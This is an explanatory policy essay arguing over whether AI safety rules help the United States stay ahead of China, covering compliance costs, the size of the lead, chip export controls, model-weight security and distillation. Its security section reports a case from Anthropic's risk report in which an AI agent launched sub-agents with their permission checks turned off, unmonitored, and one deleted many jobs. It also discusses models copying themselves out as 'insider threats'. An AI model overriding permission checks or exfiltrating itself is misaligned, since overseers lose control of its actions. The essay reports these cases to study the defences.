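# Arguments that AI safety helps the United States win the race with China

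## What is the argument that AI safety helps the United States win, and who makes it?

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. China usually comes up when Americans debate whether the law should require this work. Politicians of both parties describe AI as a race between the two countries, and some argue that safety rules would make the United States lose. People who make the competitiveness case for safety reply that safety measures help the United States stay ahead of China.

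Talk of a race began before ChatGPT. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls that restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment abroad, above all to China. President Trump continued the rivalry with a different policy. On his first day in office in January 2025 he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report basic safety information, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the idea of a race with China is central to the administration's turn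 against regulation.

### The claim that safety will lose the race

Vice President JD Vance gave a well-known statement of this view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by reliable power plants and chip factories. He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off, because it deters people from taking the risks that progress needs (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He also said that small firms struggle with endless compliance costs, as they do under Europe's data-protection law. Because the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, he said, politicians should ask who benefits when one of them requests safety rules. He added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". Elsewhere he has warned that if Americans pause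 to work on safety, they could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". All four witnesses he called were company executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the computing provider CoreWeave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that the United States was ahead and that China was not far behind. In an interview after the hearing, published as *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz said that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily".

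Marc Andreessen had made the case two years earlier. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his venture-capital firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) in June 2023, he dismissed fears that machines would kill people and named Chinese dominance as "the single greatest risk of AI". *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his concern that China's leaders want AI for population control at home and will sell the same tools to other governments, on top of the 5G networks that Chinese firms supply. Andreessen had also noticed that officials in Washington who wanted to damage technology companies would tell him, once he mentioned China, that those companies had to succeed.

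Together, these arguments depend on four assumptions: safety rules slow American developers, China does not burden its own developers equally, the gap between the two countries is small enough for the delay to matter, and defeat would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", relied on the second when he complained that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". People who argue that safety helps the United States compete mostly grant that the gap is small and that losing would be bad. They deny that the rules slow anyone much, or argue that safety brings gains that outweigh the delay.

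### What counts as winning, and what counts as safety

Much of the disagreement comes from two loosely defined words. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) ask what it means to beat China in AI, and Washington has no settled answer. According to Transformer, many in the Biden administration came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) was close, and that whoever built it first would hold a lasting advantage. On that view, the winner is the country with the best frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). For Sacks, by contrast, the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

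In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy institute, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) care more about the use of AI in each country's factories, ports and hospitals, and suspect that China may be years ahead there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is talking about military AI, where he says "speed wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worries about which nation sets the global standard. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a guest in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review*, emphasizes computing power. A claim about "the lead" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies whether it refers to computing power, months between comparable models, or use.

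The case for export controls depends on what the United States is trying to win. Denying China chips makes sense if the goal is to build the first AGI. But the controls also push customers toward Chinese suppliers, which hurts if the goal is worldwide use of American technology. Sacks has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Similarly, a safety test that delays a release by two months could matter a good deal in a contest for the best model but hardly at all in a contest over how many hospitals use AI. Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can win in the ordinary sense, because they see no point at which an AI race would end, as the race to the Moon did when someone got there.

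"Safety" also has several meanings. It can mean alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It can mean preventing misuse, for instance by someone who wants help with a weapon. It can also mean AI security, which is protecting AI systems and the secrets behind them from theft, tampering and attack. The most important of those secrets are the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run it. A rival can also gain a lot without the weights through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Some companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. This may spread a country's technology quickly, which helps if winning means widespread use, but it leaves no secret weights to protect and lets strangers remove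 the safeguards.

Vance's speech shows the effect of this confusion. He mocked safety but a few minutes later promised to protect "American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse", so he supported AI security and preventing at least some misuse. He seems to have been objecting to regulation and to what he saw as political bias in AI systems, such as image generators that made George Washington black. The White House made a similar association between safety and political bias in the Action Plan, which proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks. The argument that safety helps the United States compete does not depend on any of those topics.

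Showing that safety work is useful does not by itself show that Congress should require it. Cruz and Vance object to rules, and a company that guards its model weights because doing so is profitable needs no rule. An advocate of legislation also has to argue that companies left alone will do too little, perhaps because a theft that costs one firm some revenue does the country far more harm.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

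Defenders of safety rules make two different claims. The weaker claim is that the burden of safety is too small to matter. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), a paper from an advocacy group, puts the cost of mandatory tests before release at under 0.5 percent of training costs, and the essayist Scott Alexander has also argued that safety rules would not make America lose the race. Even if they are right, safety may not help America win. The stronger claim is that safety adds to America's lead. This can be true even if safety has some drawbacks, provided the gains are larger, but people who make this claim need to explain where the gains come from.

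Many advocates make both claims, as the Center for AI Policy does when it adds that safer AI would earn trust and so spread faster. But one can be true without the other. The 0.5 percent figure covers tests of the most powerful models. Security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service is a much bigger undertaking, so advocates who promise the benefits of that security should not cite the 0.5 percent figure as its cost.

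Four mechanisms support the strong claim.

Better security protects American secrets from foreign rivals. A frontier model is expensive to train, and a rival who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the race, think security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop state-backed intruders.

Safer military systems are more dependable. If commanders cannot predict how a system will behave, they will either hold it back or use it and regret it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued along these lines in a 2024 speech. Hegseth has taken the opposite position, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

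Precautions may prevent a disaster that would turn the public against AI. After a serious accident, Congress might pass restrictions far harsher than those in any safety bill it is now considering, or customers might refuse to use AI, while Chinese developers carried on.

Safety may also win buyers abroad. The argument is that foreign governments and companies will prefer systems they have reason to trust, and that the country that supplies them will have more say over the world's standards. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has a simpler theory in Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025). He argues that people everywhere will choose American tools if they are the best available, as a billion Indians chose WhatsApp.

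Klaassen and McDonald apply the point about trust to Americans. They cite a 2025 survey by Edelman, a public-relations firm, in which 72 percent of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies. They conclude that outside testing and open oversight are preconditions for wide use in a democracy. The survey is not enough to support this conclusion. They attribute Chinese trust to two decades in which digital technology visibly improved daily life, under a government that presented it as part of a national revival, and safety rules are not part of their explanation. The gap in trust may well hold back American adoption, but regulation might do little to close it.

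### Who makes the case and who rejects it

The argument's supporters come mostly from the national-security side of Washington and from groups worried about catastrophic risk. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two think tanks with long ties to the defense establishment, have worked on protecting model weights and controlling advanced chips. Gregory Allen runs AI work at a third such think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In an NPR report (Shivaram, 2025), he conceded that overregulation is a reasonable worry but warned that dropping safety and security altogether could give China an opening to lead on them.

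Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-known corporate advocate on this side. Its founders were researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter export controls. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly while keeping chips from rivals, an idea he credited to a RAND draft.

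Some former officials also make this case, though their argument for chip controls doesn't require a view on alignment. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology in Biden's White House, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that without the controls the race would be much tighter today. His former colleague Ben Buchanan says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the administration justified the controls by uses such as nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, before it even considered very powerful AI. Safety advocates who back the controls also do so because a longer lead gives American developers time to test their systems before a rival catches up.

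The people and groups making this argument are less independent of one another than they may appear. RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University institute, both took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Several people behind the 2022 controls had worked at CSET. The foundation also has close links with Anthropic. Transformer, which sets out these connections, discloses that its own main funder is the same foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

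Business groups and free-market institutes reject the case because they think safety rules slow innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) on the day of the senator's hearing. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute welcomed the Paris speech as a break with earlier summits, where it said opponents of innovation had tried to slow or pause AI. Andreessen can now press the point from an official position, since he advises the President as a member of a science and technology council, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

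This camp also has funding. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. Transformer concedes that some people who make this argument are sincere.

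Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, fits neither camp. He argues in *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. If he is right, the strong claim may hold for some measures and fail for others, so each measure has to be judged separately.

The last group of critics wants more safety but objects to the competitiveness case because making it means accepting the race. The Center for AI Policy itself called zero-sum competition a dangerous framework, then set the worry aside to keep its paper manageable. Arbel and Tokson put that worry first, arguing that talk of a race rewards speed over caution and helps create the rivalry it describes. Yet the alternative they recommend is American leadership through AI that is "genuinely more useful, capable, reliable,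 and safe", which is close to the strong claim but avoids the word "race".

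## How much would safety rules slow American developers?

Whether the burden of safety is too small to matter depends first on what the law requires. The best-known American laws on frontier models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Scott Alexander summarizes their shared requirements in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay that defends the weak claim at length. The largest developers must publish the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. They must also adopt and publish a safety policy, and must not retaliate against employees who report violations. They must test whether a model could hack critical infrastructure, create a biological weapon or otherwise cause mass casualties. If it could, or if such an incident occurs during testing, they must tell the government.

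Nothing on this list requires a company to wait or get permission before releasing a model, but some advocates want stricter rules. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) proposes that Congress require companies to test their most powerful models and release only those that pass or whose risks the company has reduced. Reporting requirements take up staff time, but this rule may delay a release if the model fails its test.

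### The cost as a share of training

Wilson worked at the Center for AI Policy, and the calculations in her article match the center's October 2024 estimate of under 0.5 percent. She puts the cost of a good set of tests at about $235,000, which is 0.12 percent of the $191 million that Google is thought to have spent on training Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for GPT-4. This doesn't cover repairing a model that fails, which her proposal would also require.

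Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work and forecast that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, so he raised his estimate to 1 percent. He expected safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location, and he added another 1 percent for those. If the United States can train a model ten times bigger than China's best, a 2 percent overhead reduces that to about 9.8 times.

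Both estimates put the share low, but their figures for the price of the tests differ a hundredfold. Spending $25 million on testing Gemini would have added 13 percent to Google's training bill, so Alexander's low percentage depends on very large training budgets. That is reasonable for the companies these laws cover. It also partly answers Vance's complaint about small firms, as long as the laws apply only to the most powerful models. The Center for AI Policy points out that small companies cannot afford to train those models, with or without regulation.

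All these figures are forecasts, and none comes from a company's accounts of what it spent to comply. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 summary on the legal-news site Mondaq.

### Krishnan's objection

The essayist Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that the testing budget is a poor measure of the slowdown because no company can keep its testers apart from everyone else. Engineers wait for approvals, meetings multiply, and the company tries fewer ideas each month. Krishnan's example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent.

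He may well be right about Facebook, but he has no measurement of the slowdown, and he grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also doesn't mention that Alexander had already multiplied his estimate by ten to allow for these costs. They disagree about whether multiplying by ten was enough.

Krishnan also worries that safety rules would make hiring harder. AI companies compete for brilliant 22-year-olds, and he doubts that people like that want more compliance work. One reader commented on the essay that the strong researchers he knows generally want to build AGI with some care, and that many of them have moved to Anthropic. Even if rules did annoy researchers, few would leave for China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay and have fewer chips for experiments. Of 100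 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Krishnan's argument that rules accumulate is harder to dismiss. Financial rules grew after 2008 and aviation rules grew after the attacks of 2001, and he expects AI rules to grow too. States have already taken different approaches. He cites a Washington bill on deepfakes, a California bill on disclosing training data and a Utah bill requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Alexander's estimate covers only the next round of safety demands. Nobody can estimate the burden of later rounds, and Alexander concedes that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day.

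Alexander and Krishnan also read Colorado's 2024 AI Act differently. Alexander says the act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks such laws could do real damage, because they burden thousands of small users rather than a few giant developers, and because China hopes to win through wide use of AI. Krishnan thinks the act shows that rules on models spill over into applications. It is a poor example of that, since it regulates users directly, but it does show that state legislatures pass both kinds of law and that companies have to comply with both.

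Krishnan thinks that whether safety rules would make the United States lose the race depends on what sort of future one expects, and he sets out the possibilities as a tree. The first branch depends on whether AI will soon do the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If it will and the race is close, every month matters, and rules that really slow developers would be a disaster. If it will but the tenfold advantage in computing power lasts, there is time for safety work, and being six months slower might be fine.

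If AI progresses gradually and the best model decides the contest, regulation does almost no harm if the American advantage is lasting, and is a small but real drag if China can erode it. If progress is gradual but wide use decides the contest, the effect depends on whether the rules reach the businesses that use AI. The stakes also depend on how powerful AI becomes. If it becomes godlike, "losing is forever", but if it turns out to be an ordinary technology, the loser ends up like Europe, which Krishnan considers tolerable.

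The tree is more useful than the accompanying simulation, in which the Claude model assigned its own probabilities to 1,024 possible worlds. Krishnan does not claim that the simulation's result is accurate.

### From money to days

Delay needs separate treatment from cost, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, and that a safety rule adds a fraction x to the cost of training. A developer with a fixed budget must then train a model that is smaller by a factor of 1 + x. Growth makes up the difference after t years, where 5^t = 1 + x. So the time lost, in years, is

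t = ln(1 + x) / ln(5)

If safety rules raised the cost of training by 2 percent, as Alexander estimates, they would delay a developer by about 4.5 days. An increase of 10 percent, five times that estimate, would delay it by 22 days. A rule that makes a developer wait 30 days for test results delays it by 30 days, however rich it is. A rule would have to raise the cost of training by 14 percent to cause the same delay through expense alone.

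Alexander's estimate of 1 percent for the current laws has to cover delay as well as money, but it amounts to only a little over two days. If complying with a law delays a model by a week, his estimate is too low. On money, though, he is right by a wide margin, because even a burden several times his estimate would set developers back only weeks. Krishnan's objection is therefore strong only where complying with a rule takes up calendar time.

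How much a 30-day waiting period slows a developer depends on what work can continue during testing. A company can train its next model while testers examine the finished one, and its own engineers can use the finished one in the meantime. Each release then comes 30 days later than it would have, but the delay does not grow. If testing occupies the people or chips that the next training run needs, the company loses another 30 days with every model, which would be two months a year for a developer that trains two big models a year. A law that sets a deadline for testers, or lets developers carry on with other work, may therefore save more time than one that makes the test cheaper.

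### How long is the lead?

A thirty-day delay would be serious if the American lead were four months, but trivial if it were two years. Alexander bases his estimate of a one- to two-year lead on chips. He estimates that the United States has ten times China's total computing power, which would equal about 17 months of growth if computing power grows fivefold a year.

Comparisons of finished models give a shorter American lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 the group found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This compares open and closed models rather than countries, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

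Epoch's test is lenient. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from resampled test results, and it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of those runs. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates the frontier has been gaining. In Epoch's direct comparison of the two countries, the gap between Chinese and American models has also averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four months to 14.

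The true gap may be wider. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones, and that American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside services that run Chinese models for these tests may degrade them. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), which tests models for the Commerce Department, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

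Other observers think China has nearly caught up. MeriTalk (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. But a small percentage gap can take months to close. Epoch's eight points are only about 5 percent of a top model's score, yet frontier models take seven months to gain them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case by looking at paid work. It says that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue, but models half a year behind could still do many of those jobs. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Seven months is a fair working figure for the lead in models, and a 30-day delay would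 use up about a seventh of it.

The American lead in models is much shorter than the lead in chips would suggest, mainly because the first company has to find out what works, and following it takes less computing power. In Epoch's data, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates, with low confidence about GPT-5, that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train its model as Moonshot did.

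Some of the Chinese labs' progress comes from ordinary diffusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers who gossip, change employers or rebuild a breakthrough from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Distillation explains more of the progress. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses a newer estimate of a sixteenfold American advantage and says that chips alone should leave China 13 months behind. At fivefold annual growth, a sixteenfold advantage would mean almost 21 months, so the 13-month figure presumably also allows for better training methods. The article reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, agrees that Chinese labs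 distill American models but told a House committee that this does not fully explain their progress. He credits them with genuine innovations, particularly in getting more out of few chips.

The United States therefore does not have, in practice, the 17-month lead that Alexander's chip count implies, and his 9.8-to-10 comparison makes the American position look safer than it is. But Chinese labs that learn partly from American models also have to wait when those models come out later, so a 30-day delay in releases might shorten the lead by less than 30 days. How much less depends on how much these labs copy rather than discover for themselves, and Chan's testimony suggests that they discover a good deal.

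Much of Krishnan's tree depends on whether the American lead lasts. Alexander expects China to need until about 2035 to compete seriously on computing power, and spending supports his view for now. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. Chan also confirms that Chinese policymakers are aiming at wide use of AI rather than AGI. Krishnan replies that Beijing has an extraordinary record of redirecting money once it sees an opportunity, and that the head of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence. A change in Chinese policy would not produce advanced chips quickly, but it could shorten the period in which American developers can slow down without losing their lead.

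### Chip exports make a bigger difference

Alexander's strongest comparison is between safety rules and chip sales to China. He cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips into China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to ten, and if Washington also allowed direct sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about two. The drop from ten to two is fivefold, equal to a full year of growth at the rate used above, while a 2 percent safety overhead would set American developers back four and a half days.

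That overstates the contrast somewhat, because the IFP ratios describe only the chips added in one year. The older stock would soften the effect until sales had continued for some time. The worst case also didn't happen in 2026. The US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off to protect China's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are designed for games and fall just below the export limits.

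Chinese companies got access to advanced chips mainly by renting them. The export rules stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips but did not stop them from using the same chips in data centers abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there on rented servers and fly home with it. Even so, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese labs were under heavy pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and that their models might fall as much as nine months behind.

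Chan thinks the export controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and Chinese chips had almost 41 percent of it in 2025. Alexander answers that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Americans sold it, as it has in other industries. When people say that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, he asks whether America should adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter to toughen up its own engineers, and they drop the argument.

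He also notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have worked to loosen the chip controls. This gives reason to doubt how much they care about America's lead, but it doesn't show that safety rules would slow developers any less. Someone could also consistently support strict chip controls and oppose safety rules.

The comparison does suggest that the United States could offset delays by extending its lead. Enforcement of chip controls can work. When Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. To manage the risks of automated AI research, IFP recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, among other measures, arguing that a longer lead would give the United States more time. Anthropic, which would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors,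 believes these two steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 30-day test looks like a small delay compared with a lead of that length.

Yet a longer lead may not settle the argument. Several people in Washington told Qian that tougher controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough.

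## Does better security at AI companies protect the American lead?

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing because the trained model is a file of weights measured in terabytes, as RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Anyone who copies the file needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its architecture (the structure of the calculations that use the weights), which they may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the American lead is measured in months between comparable models, a Chinese lab that stole the weights of the best American model would therefore erase that lead the same day.

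After a theft, the American lead would start to grow again when the Americans finished their next model. To stay level, the Chinese lab would have to steal again or use the stolen model to build better ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, argues that a stolen model could help build better ones by assisting with AI research, generating training data, and being distilled into smaller models that need fewer chips. This would partly get around the export controls, though a lab short of chips would still struggle to serve a large stolen model to millions of customers. A theft would therefore do more damage if AI can do much of the work of building the next model.

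### Keeping spies out and models in

Many measures that stop a thief would also stop a model from escaping. For instance, a developer can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the servers can send out one gigabyte an hour, copying it takes almost 12 weeks, whether a Chinese agent starts the copy or the model does. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights stops both a bribed engineer and a model that has obtained one engineer's password.

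*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, applies the term "insider threat", which security staff use for disloyal employees, to a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes plans to keep central records of the company's development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by "insiders (both human and AI)". A senator who considers rogue AI science fiction can support such measures to keep out Chinese spies, and a safety researcher with no interest in China can support them to catch a misbehaving model.

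The overlap is incomplete, because background checks and armed guards don't protect against a model that already has legitimate access to company systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, gives an example. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of this, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still misses some use of sensitive clusters.

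### What it takes to stop a state

RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. These methods range from ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords, to eavesdropping, break-ins, compromised suppliers and bribed employees. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, since a thief needs only one way in. RAND also defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop.

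| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, login with a second factor |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
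| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from the national-security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought level 3 would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels therefore reflect informed opinion, which is least certain about the attackers who matter most in a contest with China.

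AI companies do not publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were completing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3 but cites no evidence. Anthropic's admission is better evidence because it does not flatter the company. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard that would cover them.

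Progress toward level 5 will be slow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of the requirements for that level, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. It argues that work must start now if level 5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Today's security may protect the American lead from criminals and disgruntled employees, but no company yet has the defense that advocates describe when they promise to keep frontier models from Chinese intelligence.

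### Unreleased models

Theft matters most for models that outsiders cannot use. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at CSET, discussed Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a congressional commission on China. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Lohn added that companies with such models hold a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which makes them even more tempting targets. Anthropic also has a model it does not plan to release at all, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

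The Cipher Brief's article calls the theft of internal models the real risk to American interests and warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these models than American officials do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies secure them first, at least well enough to stop most state hacking groups. Some internal models have no safeguards, and researchers have deliberately trained others to misbehave to study the results. Internal models should also be easier to isolate, because only the company's staff need access to them. Commercial models have to answer customers over the internet at all hours, which RAND treats as a serious obstacle to isolation.

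Protecting the weights does not prevent every leak of an unreleased model. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to an early version of Mythos for about two weeks. Nobody took the weights, but the contractors could use the model without them.

### Ideas are harder to guard

A rival can also steal the methods that make training efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 27 months of new methods would offset a tenfold advantage in computing power. Such methods are especially valuable to a country short of chips, but it gains only from stealing those it has not already worked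 out.

A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The follow-up lists 44 ways ideas can leak. The experts rated the leaks that happen through people, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it.

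RAND again defines five security levels. The first two consist of good practices that many companies may already follow, and the third adds programs to detect disloyal employees and formal rules about who can see which information. The top two might require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with daily work more than guarding the weights does, because researchers have to talk to one another.

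### How knowledge reaches China without a break-in

Distillation requires only access to a model's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

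These counts come only from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the Chinese models improved. But if distillation closes about half the gap between the two countries' models, as IFP estimates, it has helped Chinese labs more than any known theft of weights. Lohn told the commission that it is unclear whether distilling a competitor's model violates laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

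Safeguards against misuse may help protect the American lead. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to distill the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered so much. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic is describing the success of its own product, but this is unusually direct evidence for the strong claim, since a measure meant to stop criminals also kept an ability from a Chinese rival. The episode also suggests why an advocate might want a rule for the whole industry, as one company's safeguards may simply send a rival to the competitor with the weakest ones.

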